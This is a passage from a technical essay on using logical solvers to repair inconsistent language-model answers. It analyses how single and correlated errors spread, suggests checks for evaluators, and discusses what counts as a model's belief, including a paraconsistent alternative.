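Gui and Shen compare this with a joint decoder, which collects all the answers and returns the consistent assignment that differs from them on the fewest facts, choosing at random in a tie. This is MaxSAT with equal weights, except that it flips answers instead of retracting them. For two-literal rules, they prove that a single error costs the joint decoder one fact on average if k is 1 or 2, and nothing if k is 3 or more. The whale rules include all of these cases. In each row below, one answer is wrong and the other three are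 right:

| Wrong answer | Facts it would change (k) | Chance of acceptance in sequence | Average cost in sequence | Average cost with joint repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not mammal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no lungs | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| gills | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

The false answer "not mammal" causes no conflict, because an animal with lungs that is neither a fish nor a mammal could be a bird. "No lungs" conflicts only with "mammal", so the joint decoder has to flip one of the two at random. This leaves either no wrong answers or two, an average of one. "Gills" and "fish" each conflict with at least two true answers, so the smallest repair is to flip the false answer.

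The averages in the sequential column assume a random question order. Asking about "fish" first always admits that error, while asking about any of the other facts first always prevents it. No fixed order prevents every error. In a chain of rules such as "a poodle is a dog, a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal", starting with "poodle" lets a false yes spread to "dog", "mammal" and "animal", while starting with "animal" lets a false no spread to "mammal", "dog" and "poodle".

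### Rules that share a premise

The balance between the chance of acceptance and the damage can fail when rules have several premises. Suppose a system asks a model whether a whale is a fish. For each of ten properties that fish have and whales lack, such as gills, it also asks whether fish have the property and whether whales have it. The system has ten rules of the form "if a whale is a fish and fish have gills, then a whale has gills". All ten share the premise that a whale is a fish, and the model gets only that answer wrong.

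That answer alone contradicts nothing. The system can reject it only if, for at least one property, it has already accepted both that fish have it and that whales don't. For r rules with s premises each, Gui and Shen calculate the average cost by giving every question a random time between 0 and 1. If the wrong answer arrives at time u, the chance that the other s facts in a particular rule have all arrived earlier is u to the power s. The system accepts the error if this has happened for none of the r rules, and one fact per rule then becomes wrong, in addition to the premise itself:

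average cost = (r + 1) × ∫₀¹ (1 − uˢ)ʳ du

For ten rules with two premises, the system accepts the error 27% of the time and then gets 11 facts wrong, an average of about 3. The formula gives these values for other cases:

| Rules sharing the premise | Two premises per rule | Three premises per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 19.4 |

For large r, the loss of accuracy grows in proportion to r^(1 − 1/s), which is the square root of r when there are two premises. In each rule, the last fact the system reaches becomes wrong. So it may conclude that whales have gills, or keep the correct answer about whales and conclude that fish don't have gills.

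The amplification disappears if the system takes "if a whale is a fish, it has gills" as a known rule instead of asking the model whether fish have gills. That rule has two literals, so the error again leaves one fact wrong on average. BeliefBank's collected implications have this form. REFLEX gets both premises from the model, which would expose a sequential method to this kind of error, but it repairs all its statements jointly. With two or more such rules, the joint decoder always corrects a single error in the shared premise.

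The effect is also limited to one answer. In the example with ten rules, an error in any of the other 20 answers makes exactly one fact wrong, so the average over all 21 answers is only about 1.09 wrong facts per error.

### Tests with records and model answers

Transitivity can spread errors much further. Gui and Shen study systems that decide which records describe the same thing, such as different citations of one paper. If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. This rule is a clause with three literals. One wrong answer of "different" can therefore split a whole group. Splitting eight matching records into groups of one and seven makes 7 pairs wrong, and splitting them into two groups of four makes 16 wrong.

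In a simulation with 100 records of the same paper, each answer about a pair was wrong with probability 0.1. When the system accepted answers in random order, 45.8% of the pairs were wrong on average. When it began by comparing one fixed record, called the pivot, with all the others, 17.4% were wrong. Both methods produced consistent groupings that were less accurate than the original answers.

Gui and Shen then used real answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 62,423 pairs of matching citations from the Cora dataset. The shares of wrong pairs were as follows:

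| Method | Wrong pairs |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 6.6% |
| Most similar pairs first | 5.7% |
| Pivot first | 8.1% |
| Random order | 15.3% |

Starting with the most similar pairs did best here, although in theory it should do badly when errors are spread evenly. The model's error rate was 2.2% on the questions this order depended on, compared with more than 8% on those the other two orders depended on. The difference between the similarity and pivot orders could be due to chance, but the pivot order's advantage over the random order was clearer.

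The position of the errors also matters. Gui and Shen kept the number of wrong answers for each paper the same but moved them to random pairs. The number of wrong pairs per original error rose from 2.19 to 3.55 for random order, and from 0.85 to 3.48 for similarity order. Real errors were therefore less harmful than independent ones, possibly because real errors cluster around a few unusual records. If a model wrongly calls one record different from all the others, leaving that record out of the group creates no new wrong pairs.

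In a harder test that mixed similar papers, all three orders ended with more wrong pairs than the original 2,290. The pivot order had 2,603, the similarity order 2,759 and the random order 3,347. These tests cover only sequential methods, so they don't show whether joint repair would have done better on the same answers.

### When two answers are wrong together

The calculations for a single wrong answer are reliable only when two errors in the same set are rare. If errors are independent and each answer is wrong with probability ε, the chance that two particular answers are both wrong is ε², which is much smaller than ε when ε is small. If the errors have a common cause, that chance can be as high as ε, so cases with two errors, which the calculations leave out, can be as frequent as cases with one.

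Joint repair loses its advantage when related answers are wrong together. If "fish" is the only wrong answer about the whale, the joint decoder always corrects it. If "fish" and "gills" are both wrong, flipping them changes as many answers as flipping "mammal" and "lungs", so the decoder chooses between the two repairs at random. Half the time, it returns a consistent description of a fish, with all four answers about the whale wrong.

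Even independent errors are often too common. If five answers are each right 80% of the time, roughly the accuracy of the models in the case-file study, the chance of two or more errors is 26%.

### How working systems spread errors

Weak rules led BeliefBank's solver to reverse the correct answer "a rat is not a cat". These were probably the backward rules, which go from a property, such as having a tail, to a list of all the animals that have it. Such a rule is false for a rat if its list leaves out rats, but calling the rat a cat satisfies every rule whose list includes cats. Suppose each backward rule had a weight of 0.3, and the model's answer and the rule that a rat is not a feline had a combined weight of 1.9. Seven backward rules, with a combined weight of 2.1, would then be enough to reverse the answer. Adding their weights treats them as seven separate pieces of evidence, although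 they may all be wrong for the same reason.

Kassner and colleagues also found that including a model's earlier answers in the prompt could spread a mistake. Their model correctly answered that a poodle is a dog, but when the prompt included its earlier false answer that a poodle is not a mammal, it answered that a poodle is not a dog. A solver could have found the problem in the original two answers, which contradict each other because dogs are mammals. The new answers are consistent with each other even though both are false.

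ConCoRD needed its adjustment for entailments because the solver can otherwise reject a true answer when the model rejects a few of its consequences. Suppose the model correctly accepts that a sparrow is a bird, with a weight of 2.94, and ten other statements follow from it. The model accepts eight of these and confidently rejects two, also with a weight of 2.94 each. If each entailment has a weight of 2.3, keeping "bird" breaks two entailments with a total weight of 4.6, while rejecting "bird" overrides a single answer with a weight of 2.94, so the solver rejects it. The eight accepted consequences don't help, because an entailment also holds when its "if" part is false.

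The adjustment by Mitchell and colleagues adds a penalty of half each entailment's weight whenever "bird" is false. The penalty for rejecting "bird" is then 2.94 plus ten times 1.15, or 14.4, so the solver keeps it. This treats accepted consequences as evidence for the statement that implies them, which is often reasonable but resembles the backward reasoning that led to the rat being called a cat.

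With the smaller question-answering model, BeliefBank's collected rules gave slightly more consistent answers than the estimated relations did, but the answers were less accurate, as measured by F1. The consistency comparison favours the collected rules, though, because those same rules determine the consistency score.

For REFLEX, Kassner and colleagues sorted the causes of failure in 50 questions that the system answered incorrectly:

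| Cause | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | 30% | No rule that a person can live with one lung |
| False belief that the solver did not correct | 30% | River deltas are water reservoirs |
| Bad rule | 10% | Breathing is a movement, so some people don't mind stopping for an hour |
| Ambiguous statement | 10% | "Always" taken literally |
| Several valid answers | 10% | Oxygen and water can both fill a beach ball |

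According to the paper, the shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several causes, but the printed figures total 90%. The figures are rough estimates from a small sample.

Two of these causes affected a test question about which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The expected answer is mountain glaciers, but REFLEX rejected glaciers because the model was confident that they won't always exist, which is arguably correct. REFLEX accepted river deltas because the two false beliefs about reservoirs described earlier outweighed the model's one correct answer about deltas, just as "fish" and "gills" can outweigh "mammal".

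The analysis covers only 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the solver introduced an error rather than failing to remove one. The nearly unchanged overall accuracy doesn't show this either, because it could result from a few corrections and a few new errors or from many of each.

### Checks for an evaluator

An evaluator should therefore count separately how many wrong answers the repair removed and how many right answers it discarded. The evaluator should also compare precision, the share of retracted answers that were wrong, with the precision of random retraction. If the rules are true, every conflict between two answers contains at least one error, so retracting one of the two at random is right at least half the time. About 72% of the changes ConCoRD made to the larger model's answers were right, while random retraction would have achieved at least 50% if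 all of ConCoRD's relations had been true. The errors that remain should be counted too, especially those that caused no conflict.

Planting errors is an easy way to measure both. The evaluator starts with a set of correct answers, reverses one at a time, runs the repair and counts how many final answers are wrong. Gui and Shen used this method to check their formulas. Reversing pairs of answers that could plausibly be wrong together, such as "fish" and "gills", would also test how the system handles errors with a common cause.

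An evaluator should check calibration for pairs of answers as well as for single answers. Besides checking that answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, the evaluator should compare how often two answers connected by the rules are both wrong with how often they would both be wrong if their errors were independent. In the example with "mammal" at 0.99, the correct repair depended on whether "gills" was wrong in more or less than 18% of the cases where "fish" was wrong.

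Small errors in calibration can matter too. If the errors in that example are independent, the solver keeps "mammal" only if the confidence in that answer exceeds about 0.997. That corresponds to an error rate below 1 in 362 instead of 1 in 100, and a sample of 100 labelled answers is too small to tell these rates apart. It is therefore useful to rerun the solver with somewhat different weights and report how many retractions change. This is still necessary after tuning the weights on separate data. The rat error occurred after tuning, and the best settings for ConCoRD varied by task. REFLEX's nine settings were tuned on one collection of questions and kept for the other two.

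Systems that accept answers in sequence also need to be tested with several random orders. The average can hide large differences between orders, since the wrong answer "fish" does no harm in three-quarters of them and makes all four facts wrong in the rest. Salla and colleagues measured how often the answers were still consistent after each question, but a false early answer can pass that check and make later answers wrong. The evaluator therefore has to compare accuracy across orders. If the prompts contain earlier answers, the model must answer all the questions again for each order.

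## Limits of treating outputs as true-or-false assertions

A solver works only with literals, so using one assumes that each answer makes one definite claim, that this claim is either true or false, and that the model asserts it. If any of these assumptions fails, the solver may reject an answer that had nothing wrong with it, or accept a set of answers that would change if the model were asked again.

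### Which answer is the commitment?

If a model answers yes to "Is a whale a fish?" in six samples out of ten, the system can turn this random variation into a weight by recording "fish" with a probability of 0.6. Variation caused by the prompt is harder to handle. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to questions that a model had answered correctly every time, and accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Repeated sampling without that context would have given each of the original answers the highest weight the system allows.

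Rewording and conversation also change answers. GPT-5.4 was inconsistent in about one in seven families of related questions. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, tested whether models keep their stated beliefs when a conversation partner tries to change them. They report that current methods for making models more resistant to persuasion have substantial limits that vary by model.

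A model is sometimes right to change its answer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* that only some of the information that accumulates in a long interaction should change a model's beliefs. If a user explains that the animal in question is a whale shark, for example, "fish" becomes the right answer. A system that compares answers from different points in a conversation should therefore store what the model had been told before each answer.

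Most tests of consistency use questions with a known correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model's beliefs shifted or it failed to solve the problem. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct to test whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as the context grew. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did help, but the models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent output don't necessarily go together. A solver checks only the output, so it may miss inconsistencies in the model's beliefs.

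A model's answers may not reflect a stable belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which one player sees a set of numbers, picks one, and answers questions from another player who knows only the range. A verifier then searches the transcript for contradictions, such as an answer that implies a number below 5 followed by one that implies a number above 5. A model could pass this check without picking a number, as long as its answers leave at least one number possible. Each reply is generated from the conversation so far, which can be enough to keep the answers consistent.

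A defender of solver repair can accept all this and define the model's commitment by convention. The system asks each question in a fixed wording, without any earlier conversation, and treats the result as the model's answer. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) similarly take a majority vote of three samples, store the result, and reuse it whenever the same statement comes up. This gives the solver a fixed set of literals and lets users know how the system obtained them, but it doesn't make the answers more likely to be true.

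*From Drift to Coherence* suggests that part of the variation may settle down when a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The model's own answers contain no new evidence, so on average they shouldn't change its probabilities. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and answering yes raises this to 0.8, then answering no should lower it to about 0.47, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.47 is about 0.7. The models tested broke this rule at first, but after enough repetitions their probabilities became stable and coherent. A system could use these settled probabilities as weights. They may still be wrong, since earlier answers in a prompt can reinforce a mistake, as they did when BeliefBank's model answered that a poodle is not a dog.

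### Contradictions that depend on the encoding

Even a stable answer can lose part of its meaning when it becomes an atom. "Yes" is a reasonable answer to whether whales have teeth, because sperm whales do, and to whether whales filter their food through baleen instead of having teeth, because blue whales do. Each answer is about some whales, but if the system records them as "teeth" and "not teeth", the solver will find a contradiction and withdraw a true answer.

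General statements without "all" or "some", which linguists call generics, cause more problems. "Mammals give live birth" is unsafe as a hard rule because the platypus lays eggs. A soft rule weighted by how often it holds doesn't always work either. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is an acceptable statement, but only a small minority of mosquitoes carry it. Log-odds based on that frequency would be negative, so the system would record that mosquitoes don't carry malaria.

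With vague words, a contradiction can arise even though every statement seems right. Suppose a model answers that a man of 190 cm is tall, that a man of 170 cm is not, and that one millimetre never makes the difference. The last answer becomes 200 rules, one for each millimetre between the two heights. These rules and the other two answers cannot all be true, although any 201 of the 202 statements are consistent. A solver would have to reject at least one of them, perhaps by making 183.4 cm tall and 183.3 cm not tall, a boundary that nothing in the model's answers supports.

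Other answers depend on unstated context. For example, Allen and colleagues' model could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered America. If one prompt gets a yes and another gets a no, the answers might reflect two meanings of "discovered" rather than a disagreement about the facts.

A richer encoding can handle many of these cases. The system can record "some whales have teeth", add a place and a date to each statement, or store heights as numbers in an SMT solver. But the translation then has more parts that can go wrong. If a system extracts the basic atom correctly 93% of the time, and the quantifier, place and date correctly 97% of the time each, the whole statement is right only about 85% of the time, assuming independent errors. Somebody also has to define "tall", and the model's answer may reflect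 a different definition.

Extra detail can also hide real contradictions. If a model outputs both "a whale is a fish" and "a whale is not a fish", the system could label one answer "everyday usage" and the other "biology". That might be the correct explanation, but a model can produce such a distinction for almost any contradiction when asked. The system should therefore select which distinctions to record before it checks for conflicts.

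This objection matters little for a well-written case file, where terms such as "manager" and "Room 1" already have precise meanings. It is much stronger for everyday knowledge, and ambiguous statements caused some of REFLEX's errors.

### Being sure of each answer but not of all of them

Even if the answers are stable and the encoding is accurate, it can be reasonable to hold a set of beliefs that can't all be true. David Makinson argued this in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). In his example, an author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book must contain some errors, since readers found errors in all the author's earlier books. The statements and the admission can't all be true, but the author has good grounds for each of them. Makinson concluded that the author is rational despite knowingly holding incompatible beliefs.

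If 100 independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the expected number of errors is five. Someone who accepts each claim and also expects at least one error is therefore right to do both.

A solver handles this situation badly if the system records the admission as another commitment. Suppose the model has also answered yes when asked whether at least one of its 100 answers is wrong. That answer has a log-odds weight of about 5.1, and each of the others has a weight of 2.9. The solver therefore gives up the least weight by retracting one of the 100 claims, chosen arbitrarily. The remaining 99 claims and the admission then entail that the retracted claim is false, but it is still about 95% likely to be true, so flipping it would almost certainly introduce an error.

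The admission of error only sums up the doubts about the individual claims, so treating it as separate evidence is a mistake. If the system leaves it out, the claims are consistent and the solver retracts nothing, but the result can still mislead a user. MaxSAT looks for the most probable single assignment, which here makes all 100 claims true and has a probability of only 0.6%. The probability of exactly five errors is 18%, but it is spread over about 75 million possible sets of five claims.

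There is still a good case for demanding consistency. Someone who uses all the answers together, as premises of one argument or steps of one plan, needs all of them to be true. A travel plan whose connections contradict each other can't work, however plausible each connection is. The book's author also may not believe each statement outright, but only consider each one very probable, which is compatible with expecting errors. On that view, outright belief means taking a claim for granted in further reasoning, and such beliefs should be consistent.

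The size of the conflict matters too. If n claims can't all be true, at least one is certain to be false, and the probability of at least one error can't be greater than the sum of the individual probabilities of error. That sum must therefore be at least 1, so the average confidence can't exceed 1 − 1/n:

| Claims that can't all be true | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
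| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 101 | 0.99 |

The preface argument therefore applies only to conflicts among many statements. The model's confidence was 0.9 that a whale is a mammal and 0.6 that it is a fish. These average 0.75, but the average for two mutually exclusive claims can be at most 0.5. The model has to revise at least one of them, whether we require consistent beliefs or only coherent probabilities. Most conflicts in the experiments described so far were probably of this kind, since the sets in the case-file benchmark average about five answers. The 202 statements about tall men are different, because a model could reasonably hold each of them with a confidence of 0.995.

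Probabilistic coherence is the alternative standard. It requires degrees of belief, or credences, to obey the laws of probability and lets a person or system give some credence to each side of a conflict. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a way to obtain credences from a language model. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and compare the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing:

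credence in p = agree / (agree + disagree)

"Agree" is the total probability of replies such as "yes" and "sure", and "disagree" is the total for replies such as "no" and "never". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability of replies that avoid the question. The definition doesn't require the credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1. If they don't, the model still has credences, but they are incoherent.

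Hofweber and colleagues defend coherence with a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. It uses the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. If credences are incoherent, some coherent set has a lower score whatever the facts turn out to be. For "mammal" and "fish", credences of 0.65 and 0.35 always do better than 0.9 and 0.6:

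| What a whale is | Score for 0.9 and 0.6 | Score for 0.65 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| A mammal | 0.37 | 0.245 |
| A fish | 0.97 | 0.845 |
| Neither | 1.17 | 0.545 |

Some coherent sets lack this advantage. If the system treats the original credences as independent, rules out both statements being true, and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, it gets credences of about 0.78 and 0.13. These are coherent, but they would score 1.37 if a whale were a fish, worse than the original credences.

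This standard suits the preface well, but it has its own drawbacks. Checking whether probabilities are coherent with a list of clauses is NP-complete, like ordinary satisfiability. Good calibration doesn't remove the need for this check, because *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the inconsistencies it measured were not strongly correlated with how well calibrated a model was. A user who has to act must also turn the probabilities into a decision.

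### Whose beliefs the solver repairs

Several papers in this field describe their systems as repairing a model's beliefs, but whether the systems do this depends on what counts as a belief. Under REFLEX's simple definition, a model believes a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. By this test, repair does not change the model's beliefs, because the model itself is unchanged. Only the model and solver together answer no when asked whether a whale is a fish, so Kassner and colleagues attribute the more consistent beliefs to the overall system.

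They also mention a stricter definition of belief, which requires the model to answer yes to paraphrases and implications of the statement. The original whale answers do not meet it, because the model answers yes when asked whether a whale is a fish but no when asked whether it has gills. By this definition, the model never believed that a whale is a fish, so the solver removed an answer that did not express a belief.

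The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has long defended a dispositional account of belief, on which believing something means being disposed to act and speak as if it were true. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes his version for language models, which requires a model to respond consistently with a statement whenever someone asks about it directly. Dispositions can be mixed, so a model that calls a whale a fish in some contexts and a mammal in others may have no clear belief either way. The larger system that repairs the model's answers could acquire one, but only if the repaired answer affects everything the system does. If the system answers "no" when asked whether a whale is a fish, then writes an essay about whales without consulting its stored answers, its dispositions are still mixed. The paper also warns that question answering gives only a limited view of a model's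 beliefs.

Other researchers look for beliefs inside the model. They train probes, which are small classifiers that try to read from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether such a representation is a belief:

- Accuracy: it mostly matches the facts.
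- Coherence: it fits the rules of logic and probability.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

They argue that coherence alone is not enough to identify a model's beliefs, because many internal structures would be roughly coherent. A solver's list of commitments is coherent by construction, so its coherence is no evidence that it matches anything inside the model. On this account, the solver builds a separate record and leaves the model's beliefs unchanged. The record resembles a belief only to the extent that the larger system uses it.

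Hofweber and colleagues ask whether inconsistency is a fault in a language model at all, since standards of rationality may not apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster. They grant that a model may represent the world, but argue that a representation is a belief only if being false would make it defective. Imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant isn't defective when you aren't one, although believing it would be. Initial training on text rewards a model only for predicting how the text continues. That text contains many contradictions, so a model that reproduces them has learned what its training required.

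Later training that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving the model's internal states a new function, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that these states can then be beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the demand for consistency applies. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that human raters reward answers they believe to be true, which may be false. They also point out that when a trained model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to be rational or has successfully learned from contradictory text.

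If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a solver applied to a model trained only to predict text enforces a standard that comes entirely from the user. A model trained for truthfulness is already subject to that standard, and the solver compensates when the model fails to meet it but doesn't correct the failure. Hofweber and colleagues wouldn't count even a direct edit to the model as a rational change of mind, because someone else makes the change.

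The role-play view gives even less reason to treat the answers as assertions. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed it in *Role play with large language models* (2023), which describes a chatbot as playing a character. In one of their examples, the character claims to have thought of an object for a game of twenty questions. When the player gives up, the model generates the name of an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may produce a different object that fits equally well. The model had never settled on an object, even though its character claimed to have thought of one.

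On this view, a solver edits the lines of a character the model is playing. That can be worthwhile, since developers train chatbots to play a reliable assistant and users depend on that character being consistent. But the system shouldn't combine answers from different roles, because a model playing a medieval sailor can call a whale a fish without contradicting what it says as a biology tutor.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a test of how far such a claim carries over to a model's other answers. After the model makes a false claim, the researchers ask a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes it. A grader then labels the reply as consistent with belief, inconsistent, hedged or incoherent. In the whale example, the follow-up question could be whether a whale needs to come up for air.

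*Belief Coherence in Probabilistic Decision Making* (2026) compares the probabilities a model outputs with the choices it makes, setting aside what the model really believes. It considers the stated beliefs useful if they give a self-consistent account of those choices. The same comparison is a practical test for a repaired system. If the system now answers that a drug is unsafe for people with asthma, its recommendations for those patients should change too.

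For most purposes, it is safest to attribute the repaired answers to the system and leave open what the model believes. The people who run the system choose the rules, the weights and the wording of the questions, and they can correct an answer that turns out to be wrong.

### Keeping the contradiction and changing the logic

Repair assumes that contradictions must be removed. Allen and colleagues instead keep them and change the logic. In a letter to their journal's editors, they explain that they treat a model as a summary of how people use language and judge facts, which doesn't require the model to have beliefs. They think a reasoning system should be able to handle contradictory verdicts, since sources of knowledge often contradict themselves.

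Ordinary logic can't handle inconsistent answers, because a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose the system has accepted both "a whale is a fish" and "a whale is not a fish". The first implies that a whale is a fish or the Moon is made of cheese. Since a whale is not a fish, the Moon must be made of cheese. Logicians call this explosion, and a logic that prevents it is called paraconsistent.

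Allen and colleagues prevent it by evaluating each atom twice. One prompt asks the model whether it can verify the statement, and another asks whether it can refute it. The two replies have four normal combinations:

| Can verify | Can refute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | a contradiction, or "glut" |
| no | no | no verdict, or "gap" |

Each reply can also be undefined, for example if the model fails to follow the instructions, but this never happened in their 14,400 evaluations.

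Negation swaps the two replies, so if the model both verifies and refutes "fish", it does the same for "not fish". An "or" statement is verified if at least one part is verified and neither part is undefined. A conclusion follows only if it is verified in every case where all the premises are. Suppose "fish" is a glut, meaning it is both verified and refuted, and "cheese", the claim about the Moon, is simply false. Then "fish or cheese" is verified because "fish" is, and "not fish" is also verified, but "cheese" is not. The last step of the argument therefore fails, so the contradiction about whales does not prove the claim about the Moon.

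Blocking that step also removes some useful reasoning. The clause "not fish or gills" no longer allows the system to infer "gills" from "fish", because "not fish" might be verified as well. Allen and colleagues therefore write general rules in a different form. Their version of "every fish has gills" holds only if everything verified as a fish is also verified as having gills, so the system can again infer "gills" from "fish". But under their definitions, a system with this rule that has verified that whales lack gills still can't conclude that a whale is not a fish, which is the inference a solver would use to correct the model.

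Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoning procedure remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the values, meaning that it derives everything that follows from the premises and nothing else. The proof relies on storing each value so that it can't change. It would also hold if the values were random, so it doesn't show that they are accurate.

They tested accuracy with six models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half of the answers were correct. Averaged over all the tests, asking for both verification and refutation raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers, by 0.062 compared with asking once whether the answer was true. But the scores exclude questions without a definite verdict, and the two-sided method gave no verdict on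 about 46% of the questions. It also took roughly twice as long.

The comparison favours the two-sided method, because it could skip difficult questions while the ordinary method had to answer nearly all of them. For the three larger models on SimpleQA, the two-sided method had a macro-F1 of 0.736 but gave verdicts on only 58% of the questions, while the ordinary method had a macro-F1 of 0.657. If we treat these scores as rough accuracies, the two-sided method correctly judged about 43% of all the questions and the ordinary method about 66%. Allen and colleagues describe the missing verdicts as a feature, which is fair where a wrong answer does serious harm. A better test would let the ordinary method skip the same number of questions, starting with those it was least confident about.

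The number of contradictions also depends heavily on the prompt. These are the average shares of SimpleQA questions on which the models both verified and refuted the answer:

| Models | Short prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini | 10% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | 11% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku | 4% | 20% |

On GPQA, GPT-4o's share rose from 8.2% to 50.2%. The wording of the detailed prompts may explain much of this increase. The verification prompt tells the model that its goal is not to find fault, and the refutation prompt tells it to build a case against the answer. A model that follows both instructions will often contradict itself.

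Allen and colleagues interpret gluts as real inconsistencies in a model's knowledge, which no rewording of the statement could resolve. The differences between prompts make this interpretation hard to accept for most gluts. They also report that gluts are more common than gaps, but on SimpleQA with the short prompts, gaps are more common, averaging 29% compared with 8% for gluts. The stability problem therefore remains in another form, because the verdict still depends on which prompt the system uses.

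They also built a reasoning program and tested it on statements about the safety of medicines. They entered 28 rules and 200 facts, and the program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each one. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. The program found 92 contradictions, 25 of them about a rule that opioids are not addictive, and could continue reasoning despite them.

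The contradictions in this example are between the rules and the model, and Allen and colleagues deliberately included false rules, so the result shows that the program can flag such errors when the model's answers are correct. Allen and colleagues don't report how many false conclusions it missed, which would matter more to someone checking a real collection. Like the paraconsistent program, a MaxSAT solver wouldn't have derived nonsense from these contradictions, since it never reasons from an inconsistent set. With a switch for each rule, it could also have traced all 25 opioid conflicts to the one false rule and withdrawn it, whereas the paraconsistent program lists 25 contested conclusions and leaves the rule in place.

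Keeping contradictions has an advantage over retraction because it preserves all the evidence. A specialist reviewing the collection can see that a rule supports one answer and the model another, and can look for the cause. A gap may instead indicate that a claim has no simple true-or-false answer. The model could neither verify nor refute that aspirin is safe for the heart, for example, and low doses protect some patients while increasing the risk of bleeding in others.

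Someone deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know which source is more likely to be right. A glut shows only that the sources disagree, and this logic has no weights for comparing them. Preferring the model over the rule would give the right answer about opioids, but only because the planted errors were in the rules. A system could keep both sides on record and run a weighted repair only when someone needs a decision. Allen and colleagues suggest comparing paraconsistent reasoning with classical reasoning and repair on the same model's verdicts, but have not yet done so.
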